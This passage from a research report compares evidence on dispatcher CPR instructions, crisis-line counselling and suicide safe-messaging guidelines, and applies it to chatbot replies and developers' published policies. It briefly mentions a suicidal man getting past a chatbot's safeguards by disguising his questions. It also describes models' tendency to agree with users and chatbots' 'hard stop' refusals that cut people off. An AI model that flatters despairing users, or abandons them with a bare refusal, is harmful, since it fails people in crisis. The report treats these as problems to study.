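| | | "Push hard and fast" | 26.8 seconds |

The three manikin studies agree. Most people can't judge 5 cm by feel on someone's chest, but anyone can push hard. Even changing "approximately" to "at least" made compressions about 5 mm deeper in the English trial, perhaps because "approximately" makes people afraid of pushing too deep.

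None of the wordings produced deep enough compressions on average. The registry entry for the English trial, ISRCTN's *Dispatcher resuscitation terminology study* (2017), gives a target of 50 to 60 mm, and even "hard and fast" left the typical volunteer short of it. Those volunteers had gone at least two years without practical CPR training and performed CPR for only two minutes, before most people would tire badly. In the Rodriguez trial, telling people to push as hard as they could also meant that fewer let the chest rise fully between compressions (53% against 75%), which the heart needs in order to refill.

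The Singapore study matters most because its callers were facing real cardiac arrests. With the simpler script, the wait between instruction and first compression was about 7.5 seconds shorter. The time from the start of the call to the first compression fell by about 20 seconds, so most of the improvement seems to have come before the call-taker reached the new words. Call-takers may have become faster in general, or the new script may have come with extra training. The new wording probably saved a few seconds, which is worthwhile because the change costs nothing.

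### Counting and encouragement

The call-taker stays on the line after compressions begin. HMP Global Learning Network's *How to make the most of your dispatch CPR instructions*, an article for ambulance professionals, describes good call-takers counting along, keeping pauses short and reminding the caller to push hard and let the chest rise. Giving compressions can be tiring and frightening, and a familiar voice helps. When the dispatcher in the Thai simulation briefly fell silent, most of the students stopped compressing.

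Dispatchers can also interrupt CPR by talking too much. *Drone delivery of an automated external defibrillator* describes a simulation in which a drone brought a defibrillator to the scene. People stopped compressing to listen when the dispatcher gave long instructions about the drone, while short remarks such as "help is on its way" improved their compressions.

Experiments on counting and encouragement give mixed results. In a Korean manikin trial, 32 of 33 people who heard a metronome over the phone gave chest compressions at the right speed, compared with 5 of 34 who did not hear one. But the metronome group made many more shallow compressions, possibly because they concentrated on the beat. In another Korean trial, with about 70 people, the dispatcher added encouragement to the metronome. The speed of compressions improved again, but not their depth.

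Some instructions that sound sensible make no difference. Todd Brown and colleagues (2008) had dispatchers tell some of 215 volunteers to put the phone down, which should have freed both hands, but this did not change the quality of their CPR. Today a caller can turn on the speaker, as the American Heart Association suggests.

In a Russian trial, 109 medical students treated a manikin by following either recorded instructions or a live dispatcher. The two groups performed about equally well overall (5.6 points against 5.1), and those with the recording began slightly sooner, after 86 seconds instead of 91. For a willing person with a manikin, a fixed script seems to work as well as a conversation. But medical students in a simulation won't insist that the patient is already dead, as a real caller might, and a recording could not respond to that objection.

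### What the guidelines recommend

Dainty and colleagues found 31 studies of ways to improve dispatcher-assisted CPR. Sixteen were simulations, and seven dealt with wording. They found signs that simpler language helped, but concluded that there was too little good evidence on any of the methods to justify a systematic review. They also warned that results about particular phrases may not carry over to other languages and cultures.

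The *2025 International Consensus on Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and Emergency Cardiovascular Care Science* (Bray, Smyth et al., 2025) strongly recommends that call-takers give CPR instructions for adults in cardiac arrest and that dispatch centres use standard criteria to recognise it, but it gives almost no guidance on how to phrase the instructions. Nine newer studies did not change ILCOR's view that the evidence on how to improve the instructions was too weak even for a good practice statement, its term for expert advice where research is thin.

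ILCOR recommends that call-takers teach people rescuing an adult to give compressions without breaths. The American Red Cross gives the same advice for callers who are untrained or can't remember the steps, and has call-takers support those who remember how to give breaths. Bowman explains in *Dispatchers Now Have Different CPR Instructions for Adults and Children* that the American guidelines include breaths for children, whose hearts more often stop because of a breathing problem.

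Evidence in this field is usually weak. The American Heart Association (2025) reports that only 11 of the 760 recommendations in the latest American guidelines rest on the highest level of evidence. A dispatch centre could still reasonably adopt "we are going to do CPR" and "push hard and fast" now, because both are free and no study reviewed here found that asking "do you want to?" or giving a depth in centimetres is better at getting people to act.

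### Why fewer words are enough on the phone

People who read longer warnings generally understood them better, but callers seem to do better with a few words at a time, partly because they have less left to decide. A wildfire alert has to convince the homeowner that he is in danger. The daughter didn't need convincing, and the call-taker has since worked out what is wrong and what to do, so the daughter can start compressions without knowing why her father's heart stopped.

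An alert also has to include everything the homeowner will need for the next hour, because its writer can't tell when he has finished packing the car. A call-taker can wait until the daughter says she is kneeling before telling her where to put her hands, so the daughter never has to remember more than one step. She can also ask about an instruction she doesn't understand, whereas people who read "Take shelter now" had nobody to ask whether their own house was adequate shelter.

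A call-taker needs to explain more when the caller hasn't yet decided to act. A caller who thinks it is too late to help, like a homeowner who doubts that the fire will reach him, needs a reason to act. That reason can be as short as "this is to help him in the meantime". How much to explain therefore depends more on what the person has yet to accept than on how frightened they are. A person typing to a chatbot can also ask questions, but she can't easily read the answers while doing compressions, and text on a screen doesn't give her a rhythm to follow.

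## What helps in a conversation with a suicidal person

An emergency call-taker can tell a caller to start CPR instead of asking, because the call-taker already knows what has to happen. A crisis counsellor who hears from the student knows much less. Only the student can say whether she is thinking about suicide, whether she might act tonight and who could sit with her, and she probably won't tell the counsellor any of this unless the counsellor has listened to her first.

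Trained helpers generally do six things, in roughly this order:

1. Listen, and show that they have understood.
2. Ask directly about suicide.
3. Find out how immediate the danger is.
4. Agree with the person on what to do for the next few hours.
5. Put distance between the person and anything they might use to hurt themselves.
6. Involve another human being.

The order changes when it has to. Someone who has already hurt herself needs an ambulance first.

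### Listening until the person feels understood

People usually feel better by the end of a conversation with a crisis line. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of easily accessible help for suicidal adults, 16 of them about support by phone or text. Callers and texters consistently became less distressed or less suicidal, except in a peer-support forum, where 12% of users felt worse afterwards. But most of these studies had no control group, and people tend to call when they feel worst, so some would have felt better an hour later anyway. There is less evidence about the following weeks. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* found 17 studies of effects beyond the call itself, only one of which was a randomised trial.

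For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal adults about 13 days after they had called the main American crisis line. Nearly all (97.7%) said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had done at least a little to stop them from killing themselves, but 40.8% had thought about suicide again since the call.

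Callers also rated what the counsellor had done. "Connection" covered listening, empathy and helping the caller feel less alone. "Problem-solving" meant working with the caller as a partner on their situation, and "safety work" included talking about suicidal thoughts, reasons for living and ways to stay safe. The table gives odds ratios, and a ratio of 1 means no relationship.

| What the caller reported | Suicidal thoughts returned | The call helped "a lot" |
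|---|---|---|
| Connection, per point | 0.76 | 2.09 |
| Problem-solving, per point | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| Safety work, per point | 0.87 | 1.55 |
| A plan for after the call | 0.89 (not significant) | 1.99 |
| A plan for a future crisis | 0.86 (not significant) | 2.28 |
| A mental health referral | 0.90 (not significant) | 1.07 (not significant) |

Callers who felt more connected to the counsellor were less likely to have suicidal thoughts again. The researchers compressed the connection scale to four levels and the other two scales to eight, so the figures can't show whether connection matters most, although it seems to. Someone who has felt well since the call may also remember the counsellor as kinder. The sample left out callers who needed emergency services.

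In *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016) studied 80,885 conversations from a crisis text service. In 15,555 of them, the texter later reported feeling better, the same or worse. The researchers compared how the 40 counsellors with the best results and the 40 with the worst replied when texters first explained their problem in nearly identical words. The better counsellors checked their understanding, with phrases such as "that sounds like", in 12.6% of these replies, compared with 4.1% for the others. They also thanked the texter more often (6.3% against 2.4%) and used fewer stock phrases. Their replies were longer but still short, averaging about 16 words compared with 12.

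The two groups of counsellors took conversations from the same queue in much the same way and dealt with similar problems, so easier cases probably don't explain the difference. But four in five texters didn't answer the follow-up question, and suicide was the main issue in only about 6% of conversations.

### Asking directly about suicide

Many professionals worry that asking about suicide could put the idea in someone's head. In one survey of 103 family doctors in England, a third believed that such questions could prompt thoughts of self-harm. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014), which cites that survey, reviews 13 papers on the subject published between 2001 and 2013. None reported a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts. In the largest controlled comparison, researchers asked 1,172 high-school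 students about suicide and did not ask another 1,170. Two days later, the students who had been asked were less distressed than the others.

Dazzi and colleagues also suggest that talking about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts, but their evidence is weaker here. Several of the 13 papers tested phone counselling or follow-up calls after a suicide attempt, so people got help along with the questions. Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, pooled 18 studies and found a small drop in suicidal thoughts, about an eighth of a standard deviation (g = −0.13), after people were exposed to questions or other material about suicide. That drop might partly reflect people getting better with time. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues pooled eight studies that compared people who had answered questions about suicide with people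 who hadn't. They found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress, but called for more trials with a low risk of bias.

An average can hide harm to a few people. Dazzi and colleagues describe a study in which 63 women with borderline personality disorder and past suicide attempts rated how suicidal they felt before and after research assessments. The ratings rose in 16.4% of the 764 sessions and fell in 17.5%. A letter replying to the review, *Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, objected that nobody can rule out harm to a particular participant. That is true, but a counsellor has to weigh it against the risk of not asking, because if the student is suicidal, nobody can help her stay safe tonight without knowing.

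McCabe, Garside and colleagues (2016) note in *Effective communication in eliciting and responding to suicidal thoughts* that there is considerable evidence on what to assess but little on how to ask about suicide. The main argument for plain words such as "killing yourself" is clarity, since a person can answer a vague question truthfully without revealing suicidal thoughts.

### Why risk levels predict poorly

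Sorting people who say they are suicidal into low, medium or high risk can miss those who later die by suicide. McCabe and colleagues report a national inquiry's finding that British mental health services had rated most people who died by suicide as low risk at their last contact.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose 10,000 people use a service and 10 of them will die by suicide within a year. A questionnaire rates 8of those 10 as high risk, which would be impressive, but also gives that rating to 10% of everyone else, or 999 people. More than 99% of the "high-risk" group would then survive the year. If the questionnaire caught only 4 of the 10, most of the deaths would be in the "low-risk" group. The inquiry's finding shows that a low rating is poor grounds for reassurance, but it doesn't prove that the ratings contained no information, particularly as extra care may have saved some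 people with high ratings.

*How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* points out that patients may hide some or all of their suicidal thoughts, and that these thoughts can change rapidly. A risk rating from Monday's appointment may be out of date by Tuesday night. Past suicide attempts are a strong predictor in general, but they do little to distinguish between crisis-line callers, because 52% of the callers Gould and colleagues interviewed had made one.

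In the same interviews, 51.6% of callers who had felt extremely likely to act on their suicidal thoughts at the time of the call said the thoughts had returned, compared with 27.9% of those who had felt not at all likely to. Asking callers how likely they are to act therefore helps predict whether suicidal thoughts will return, but a low estimate doesn't rule that out.

Helpers can instead ask whether the person thinks she might act tonight, whether she has decided how, and whether what she would use is within reach, because the answers change what they do next. If it is within reach, the next step is to move it, regardless of her risk score. Many helpers don't ask these questions. *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007), based on 2,611 monitored calls to 14 American centres, found that helpers did not systematically assess suicide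 risk.

Another approach is to let the person explain the danger in their own way. *Enhanced psychosocial assessment and rapid follow-up care* describes a British programme for emergency departments in which the practitioner begins by inviting the patient to tell the story that led up to the crisis. The programme also includes safety planning and follow-up contact. The study tested whether hospitals could deliver the programme, so it can't show whether the programme prevents suicide attempts.

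### Agreeing on the next few hours

Clinicians once asked suicidal patients to promise not to harm themselves. *Safety Planning*, a paper on patients leaving psychiatric hospitals, reports no evidence that these "no-suicide contracts" work. Patients may feel coerced, or hide suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing the clinician.

The usual replacement for a promise not to attempt suicide is a safety plan, developed by Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown. The helper and the person together write a short list of warning signs, ways to cope, people to contact, and ways to keep dangerous means out of reach. Unlike a promise, the plan gives the person something to do when the suicidal thoughts come back.

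Stanley and colleagues (2018) tested safety plans with follow-up calls in American emergency departments for military veterans. According to NEJM Journal Watch, five departments gave 1,186 patients a plan and an average of 3.7 calls, and four others gave 454 patients usual care. Over six months, 3.03% of patients given a plan and calls engaged in suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.29% of those given usual care. The study wasn't randomised, although *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* says it was. The researchers picked the comparison departments afterwards, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The result also depends on only 60 patients who engaged in suicidal behaviour.

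Other studies also find a benefit, though its size varies. *Emergency Department Intervention May Reduce Suicide Attempts in At-Risk Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2017) describes a programme of screening, guidance on safety planning and regular phone calls. About 20% fewer patients attempted suicide than under usual care, and the total number of attempts fell by about 30%. *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention* (Nuij et al., 2021) pooled six studies with 3,536 participants. The risk of suicidal behaviour was 43% lower with a plan (relative risk 0.57, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.80), but plans had no significant effect on suicidal thoughts. By the review's estimate, 16 people would need a plan to prevent one from engaging in suicidal behaviour. The same calculation for the veterans gives about 44, because suicidal behaviour was rarer among them to begin with.

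House (2022), in a letter published under the same title, called the conclusions of Nuij and colleagues "too sanguine". Some caution seems right, because the best-known programmes combine a safety plan with calls and other care, so it is hard to tell how much the plan itself contributes. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a narrative review, found that plans seemed to work better as part of a wider programme than alone. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) found the evidence limited, with a moderate to high risk of bias.

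### Distance from dangerous means

If suicidal thoughts can rise and fall quickly, an obstacle that takes time to overcome may keep someone alive until the worst has passed. Spahn and colleagues left restrictions on dangerous means out of their review because they considered the evidence for them already strong. But they classify these restrictions as changes to people's surroundings, and evidence for such changes doesn't show how often a person will move something out of reach because a counsellor suggested it.

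Some clinical programmes include a conversation about access to dangerous means. *Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population* describes how the American veterans' health service adopted Stanley's approach. Staff discuss access to means while the patient is still in the emergency department, then phone regularly until the patient is receiving mental health care. Since each patient receives the whole programme, the results can't show how much this conversation helps. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* reports more later suicide attempts among young people who felt less able to use strategies such as limiting access to means or calling a hotline. This hints that the conversation may help, but those young people may simply have been more unwell.

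The evidence that a counsellor's suggestion works is therefore mostly indirect. Making the suggestion is still sensible, because it takes one sentence and the person can refuse.

### Involving another person

The strongest study of what counsellors should talk about is a trial by Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2013) of the Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST) course. According to LivingWorks (2023), which sells the course, the researchers randomly assigned 17 crisis centres to training conditions, and monitors rated 1,507 calls without knowing which counsellors had taken ASIST.

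According to SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014), callers who spoke to ASIST-trained counsellors were more likely to end the call less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful. The trained counsellors kept callers on the phone longer and talked more about reasons for living, mixed feelings about dying, and friends or relatives who could help. They were no more likely than other counsellors to show empathy or build rapport, and no better at assessing risk. All the counsellors had already been trained by their own centres, so most may have been warm enough that the course had little to add. The trial can't show which of the extra topics mattered, or whether callers were safer the next day.

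Helping the people around a suicidal person may also be useful. Spahn and colleagues describe a Canadian study that compared four kinds of support, from an information session to phone counselling, for 131 relatives and friends of suicidal men. The relatives and friends reported fewer suicidal thoughts and attempts among the men in the following months. No programme did better than the others, and the men themselves did not report how they were.

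### Listening or solving the problem

Some crisis centres work mainly by listening and others mainly by solving problems. *Talk Time Differences Between Interregional and Intraregional Calls to a Crisis Helpline* describes volunteers at Samaritans, a British helpline, as listening without judging or directing the caller. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* reports that the World Health Organization's guidance for crisis lines calls for both non-judgemental support and practical steps towards safety, which leaves open when to move from one to the other.

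The argument for listening is that early advice feels dismissive. If the counsellor answers the student's first message with a breathing exercise, she may decide that the counsellor wants to get rid of her, and stop writing before she mentions what is in her room. Gould and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier evaluation of callers at imminent risk, which found that counsellors were more likely to reduce the danger without sending emergency services when callers were more engaged.

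The argument for action is that the student could be alone after a very kind conversation, with the same thing still in her room. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers during their calls and 380 of them again within three weeks. Callers became less suicidal during the call. Afterwards, according to Gould and colleagues' summary, their hopelessness continued to ease, but their intent to die did not fall further, and 43.2% had suicidal thoughts again.

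Much of the disagreement comes from studies that measure different things.

| Evidence | What seemed to help | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| 617 suicidal calls to two centres | Listening, with some support for problem-solving | Mood, urgency and agreements reached with the caller |
| 1,431 monitored crisis calls | Empathy, good contact and problem-solving | Changes during the call |
| Gould and colleagues, 437 callers | Connection, problem-solving and safety work | Callers' opinions; return of suicidal thoughts |
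| Stanley's study of veterans | A plan with follow-up calls | Suicidal behaviour over six months |
| The meta-analysis by Nuij and colleagues | Safety plans | Suicidal behaviour, which fell; suicidal thoughts, which did not |

*Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, by Mishara and Daigle, covers 617 calls. Urgency fell in 27% of the calls and depressed mood in only 14%. Counsellor and caller reached an agreement in 68%, and follow-up data suggested that callers kept over half of these agreements. In a 2007 project by Mishara and colleagues that monitored 1,431 calls, empathy and problem-solving predicted better outcomes, but "active listening" did not. The project measured active listening separately from empathy and good contact, and a counsellor can repeat someone's words back without seeming to care, so this result doesn't mean that listening is useless.

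The results for plans and warmth are compatible. Plans seem to change what people do in the next crisis more than how often they think about suicide, which may be why the plans in Gould's interviews had no clear link to the return of suicidal thoughts. Warmth may make people feel better and more willing to plan, but none of these studies shows that warmth alone prevents attempts.

In *How the helping process unfolds for clients in suicidal crises*, Cox, Wojcik and colleagues (2021) coded every counsellor message in 269 online chats with suicidal adults. In the 202 chats that ended well, counsellors began with about 88% listening and moved steadily towards problem-solving, reaching about 91% problem-solving by the end of the longest chats. In the 67 that ended badly, counsellors began in nearly the same way but later turned back towards listening and finished at 46% problem-solving. Althoff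 and colleagues found a similar pattern: better counsellors got to know the problem sooner and spent more of the conversation on solutions.

This does not show that counsellors should keep problem-solving with a person who resists. A good counsellor will go back to listening when someone rejects every suggestion, so the conversation going badly may have caused the change of style. Cox and colleagues also counted refusing a referral as one sign of a bad outcome, which favours conversations about practical steps. They classed closed questions as problem-solving, so that category would include "Are you thinking about suicide?"

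The particular method may matter less than it seems. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* (Janssen, van Raak and colleagues, 2022) compared a Dutch helpline's usual five-phase approach with motivational interviewing, which draws out a person's own reasons for change. The 756 visitors improved about equally with either method.

Together, the studies support listening first and then agreeing on at least one practical step before the conversation ends. Chatbots tend to give advice much sooner. If the person may act within minutes, though, the practical step can't wait for a long conversation.

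### A short exchange with a counsellor

Suppose the student texts a crisis line instead of a chatbot and writes that she can't see a reason to be here tomorrow. The counsellor replies, "That sounds frightening, and lonely at this hour. I'm glad you wrote. What has tonight been like?" The counsellor only wants to get her talking and offers no advice yet. The counsellor acknowledges what she wrote and shows appreciation, as the better counsellors in the study by Althoff and colleagues did more often.

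She explains that she has failed her exams and can't face her parents. The counsellor writes, "It sounds as if you feel you've let everyone down. Are you thinking about killing yourself?" The counsellor begins by checking that they have understood her. They need to ask about suicide because her opening message could have meant several things, and the reviews of direct questions give little reason to fear asking.

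She says yes, for weeks. The counsellor replies, "Thank you for telling me. Do you think you might act on those thoughts tonight?" The counsellor is asking about the next few hours, which they can do something about, and leaving out the long list of questions a risk score would need.

She says that she might, that what she would use is in her room, and that her flatmate is asleep next door. The counsellor suggests, "Could we get it out of your room tonight? Perhaps your flatmate could keep it for you." This is the first practical step, and of the five it has the weakest evidence for use in conversation. The counsellor suggests it rather than ordering it because she has to do it herself, and pressure like that of no-suicide contracts might make her hide what she is thinking.

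Her flatmate wakes up and takes it away. The counsellor writes, "I'm really glad she knows. What could the two of you do to get through until morning?" The student now has someone with her, and the question lets her help make the plan. ASIST-trained counsellors discussed friends and relatives more. Callers in Gould's interviews who made a plan were more likely to say the call had helped a lot.

Each reply is 15 to 17 words long, but a real conversation would need many more replies. The chats that Cox and colleagues studied averaged 31 turns, and the better counsellors in the text study exchanged more messages than the others (57 against 47). If the student had refused to wake her flatmate, the counsellor could have asked what made that hard and looked for another way to put the danger out of reach. According to Spahn and colleagues, crisis lines typically call emergency services only when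 someone is in imminent danger and they can't agree with that person on a less intrusive plan.

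## What guidelines, developers and laws tell a chatbot to say

Crisis counsellors learn from trainers and supervisors how to talk with someone like the student, but chatbot developers have no agreed standard to follow. The closest published advice is for journalists, campaigners and young people who write about suicide online, and much of it is about what to leave out.

### Three guides to writing about suicide

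Safe-messaging guidelines are advice on how to speak or write about suicide without making it more likely. In *Preventing suicide* (4th ed., 2023), WHO asks journalists and editors not to describe the method or place of a death, reduce it to a single cause, present suicide as a solution, or publish suicide notes. It encourages them to correct misinformation, tell stories of people who coped, and explain where to find help.

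The National Action Alliance for Suicide Prevention, an American public-private partnership, wrote guidance for charities, businesses and others outside the news media who communicate with the public about suicide. Action Alliance's *Public Messaging* explains that the news media had long had such guidance, while these groups had none. Action Alliance's *Framework for Successful Messaging* (2022) was first released in 2014. IACP (2022), a guide for police chiefs, summarises its four parts as planning ahead, avoiding harmful content, promoting hope and help-seeking, and following any specific guidelines that apply.

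The guide that comes closest to covering chatbot conversations is *#chatsafe* (Thorn, McKay and colleagues, 2023), from Orygen, an Australian youth mental health organisation. It advises people aged 12 to 25 on posts, livestreams and private messages. It discourages "committed suicide", which makes suicide sound like a crime, and "failed attempt", which implies that death would have been a success. *#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online* (Robinson, Thorn and colleagues, 2023) describes the Delphi study behind the second edition, in which a panel of young people and a panel of suicide prevention experts rated proposed items until they reached agreement. Their agreement is a good reason to take the advice seriously, but it doesn't show how a message affects the person who reads it.

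### What media coverage does to suicide rates

Much more evidence supports the media rules. WHO counts more than 100 studies, mostly from high-income countries, and these are some of the results it reports.

| What people saw or heard | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Sensational news of a celebrity's suicide (pooled studies) | Suicides rose by 13% on average over one to two months, and by about 30% for the method in the news |
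| Coverage of one celebrity's death in 2014, United States | Suicides were 10% higher over five months, or 1,841 extra deaths |
| More restrained reporting of suicides on the Vienna subway | Subway suicides fell by 75%, and suicides in the city by 20% |
| A hit song about calling a crisis line, United States | Over 34 days, calls to the line rose by 6.9% and suicides fell by 5.5%, or 245 fewer deaths |

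These studies compare suicide totals over time, so they can't show whether the people who died had seen the coverage. Some might have been grieving for the celebrity and would have been at risk however carefully newspapers reported the death. Suicides don't later fall below their usual level, which WHO takes as evidence that the coverage didn't merely hasten suicides that were about to happen. Suicides by the method in the news rise more than others, which is hard to explain by grief alone, so the rule against describing methods is one of the better supported.

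Stories about people who survive a suicidal crisis seem to have the opposite effect. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who abandons the idea of suicide when others remind him of alternatives. The first study found fewer suicides in areas where such stories had reached many people. Eight randomised trials then found benefits, and a meta-analysis found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people. Because the trials assigned people at random, they are better evidence of cause than the studies of news coverage. But suicidal thoughts are a weaker outcome than deaths, and the evidence about deaths again comes from comparing totals.

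### Which rules apply in a private chat

Most of a newspaper's thousands of readers are not suicidal, but a chatbot may be answering one person who has just said that she is. The table gives a judgement of how far each media rule still applies to a chatbot.

| Rule for public messages | In a private chat |
|---|---|
| Leave out methods and locations | Applies, even more strictly |
| Do not present suicide as a solution | Applies, even if the person does so first |
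| Name a few good sources of help | Applies, and the chatbot can choose them for the person |
| Use neutral words, such as "died by suicide" | Applies to the chatbot's words, but it should not correct hers |
| Do not blame a single cause | Applies in part |
| Tell stories of coping | Applies in part |
| Do not publish suicide notes | Becomes a rule against helping to write one |
| Keep stories off the front page and "suicide" out of headlines | Does not apply |
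| Take care when interviewing bereaved relatives | Does not apply |

A newspaper reader learns only what the reporter included about suicide methods, but someone talking to a chatbot can keep asking or disguise the question. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by a man who got past a chatbot's safeguards by disguising his questions while he was suicidal. The rule against revealing details about methods shouldn't stop a chatbot from asking whether the person has access to something they might use.

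The advice about headlines shouldn't make a chatbot vague. Thorn and colleagues see no harm in using the word "suicide", which is consistent with the reviews of direct questions. A developer who trained a model to avoid the word altogether would be applying a rule for headlines to a conversation in which the chatbot needs to ask about suicide.

**Suicide as a solution.** A news report can present suicide as a solution through a phrase such as "their suffering has ended". In a chat, the student may suggest it herself by writing that her parents would be better off without her. Language models tend to agree with their users because the people who rate replies during training often prefer agreeable ones. The chatbot needs to acknowledge that she feels like a burden without agreeing that she is one. Saltz and Leibowicz describe skilled clinicians doing this by naming the feeling and then offering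 to look at the evidence for it together.

**Single causes.** WHO is concerned that when a suicide is blamed on one cause, readers with the same problem will identify with the person who died. A lecture on the many causes of suicide would be accurate, but it wouldn't comfort the student who has failed her exams. The reply only has to avoid implying that suicide is a natural result of failing exams. It can also ask what else has been going on.

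**Stories of coping.** A chatbot has no past crisis to describe, and inventing a survivor would be deceptive. It could share a real person's account, but the trials tested finished stories, not ones introduced halfway through a conversation. Timing probably matters, because if the chatbot offers a story before the student has explained herself, she may take it to mean that other people have managed and so should she. Thorn and colleagues warn young people against comparing someone's distress with anyone else's.

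**Sources of help.** WHO recommends naming only a few services, because a long list can overwhelm people and leave them unsure which to contact. Chatbots don't always follow this: a sample reply from February 2026, reproduced by Saltz and Leibowicz, lists three crisis services, an international directory and three kinds of people to talk to. A newspaper may need to list several services because it doesn't know who is reading, but a chatbot can ask which country someone is in and give them one number that works there, though they may not use it.

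### What the guides leave out

The media guides don't cover how many questions to ask or when to stop listening and make a plan, because someone writing an article doesn't need to know. But Thorn and colleagues do give some advice on private conversations. They suggest starting by acknowledging the person's feelings, explaining exactly what caused concern and saying that you care. The person should then be able to explain in their own words, without judgement or interruption. The conversation can end with helpline details or a suggestion to seek professional help, followed by a later check-in. This resembles what good counsellors do, but it doesn't cover how long a message should be or how to spread questions over several messages.

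Some of this advice could be harmful if a developer applied it to a chatbot. Thorn and colleagues tell young people that they may end a conversation at any time, and that doing so is especially important if the other person becomes more distressed and the risk increases. That is sensible for a fifteen-year-old who is out of her depth and can fetch an adult. A chatbot that followed the same rule would leave the user just as she became less safe.

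Some chatbots have responded with something close to a hard stop, a reply that refuses or ends the conversation and gives only a crisis number. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting someone off like this may cause harm, and they point out that telling a person to call a crisis line is not a safety plan.

Clinicians have started to write rules for chatbots in particular. Four licensed mental health professionals working with Santos and colleagues, whose 2025 study Saltz and Leibowicz describe, chose five things that a reply should do:

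- acknowledge the risk explicitly
- express empathy or concern
- encourage the person to seek help
- name a specific resource
- invite the person to keep talking

The last item rules out a hard stop. The list still has no step for finding out whether the student might act tonight.

Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself, would put that step first. In an interview in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), she says a chatbot should work out whether someone is planning to act today or has thoughts that come and go, and urge human contact more firmly as distress increases. Her 40-word sample reply for an acute crisis offers to help the person through the next ten minutes, connect them with 988 (the American crisis line) and share ways to lower their stress while they are on the line.

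The reply is short and focuses on the right period of time. But in it the chatbot promises to connect the person to 988, and an ordinary chatbot can only give the number. The reply also has no question, so the chatbot would need to have judged the urgency already. Whiteside's advice comes from long experience in suicide prevention, and she does not claim to have tested this wording.

### What developers publish

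Developers differ more in what they offer besides a crisis number than in whether they offer one. Saltz and Leibowicz compared the public documents of six companies in February 2026.

| Company | Published approach | What a user may see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Reduces agreement with hopeless thoughts, and tests for it automatically | A crisis banner when software detects a risk of suicide or self-harm |
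| DeepSeek | No mention of self-harm in its terms of use | Nothing specified |
| Google (Gemini) | Blocks dangerous content, including self-harm | Crisis resources in place of further conversation |
| Meta (Llama) | Bans use for self-harm, and gives other developers a filter | Blocked replies or banners, if the developer turns them on |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Shows empathy and directs people to professional care | Crisis lines, and "grounding" exercises that turn attention to the surroundings |
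| xAI (Grok) | Bans promoting or facilitating harm to human life, including the user's own | Crisis resources, though reportedly not every time |

When asked Saltz and Leibowicz's sample question about self-harm without suicidal intent, Gemini replied much as ChatGPT did, with sympathy, several coping techniques and a list of services. The policies in this table differ more than those replies, because Google's calls for ending the conversation at the point where OpenAI's calls for offering support. A company's policy is therefore an unreliable guide to what its chatbot will tell a person. This report covers tests of the models themselves later.

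Some of these measures change the model's reply, while others display something next to it. Anthropic's banner can appear whatever Claude writes, so it gives some protection if the reply is poor. It could also shorten the reply. If the number is already on the screen and the student notices the banner, the model can use its few sentences to respond to her.

In February, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to human support. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it did not refer such cases to law enforcement because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Its later trusted-contact feature avoids part of this privacy problem because the user chooses the contact.

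Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* groups company responses into six common types of intervention, including crisis line referrals and therapeutic techniques such as grounding. Companies can offer several of these at once, which can easily make a reply long.

OpenAI has since revised the most detailed of these documents, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), aims, among other things, to prevent serious harm to users and to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. These aims can conflict in a crisis, since cutting off a conversation may be easier to defend in court than a long conversation that ends badly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, from the same month, describes additions to the Spec under which models should support users'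 relationships with other people and avoid affirming beliefs that have no basis in reality.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. It wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version drops most of the rules on style. This probably leaves the tone and length of a crisis reply more to the model.

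The change may make little difference to users. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. The student's ambiguous first message is a difficult case, because she could stop writing if the chatbot shows too much alarm or too little.

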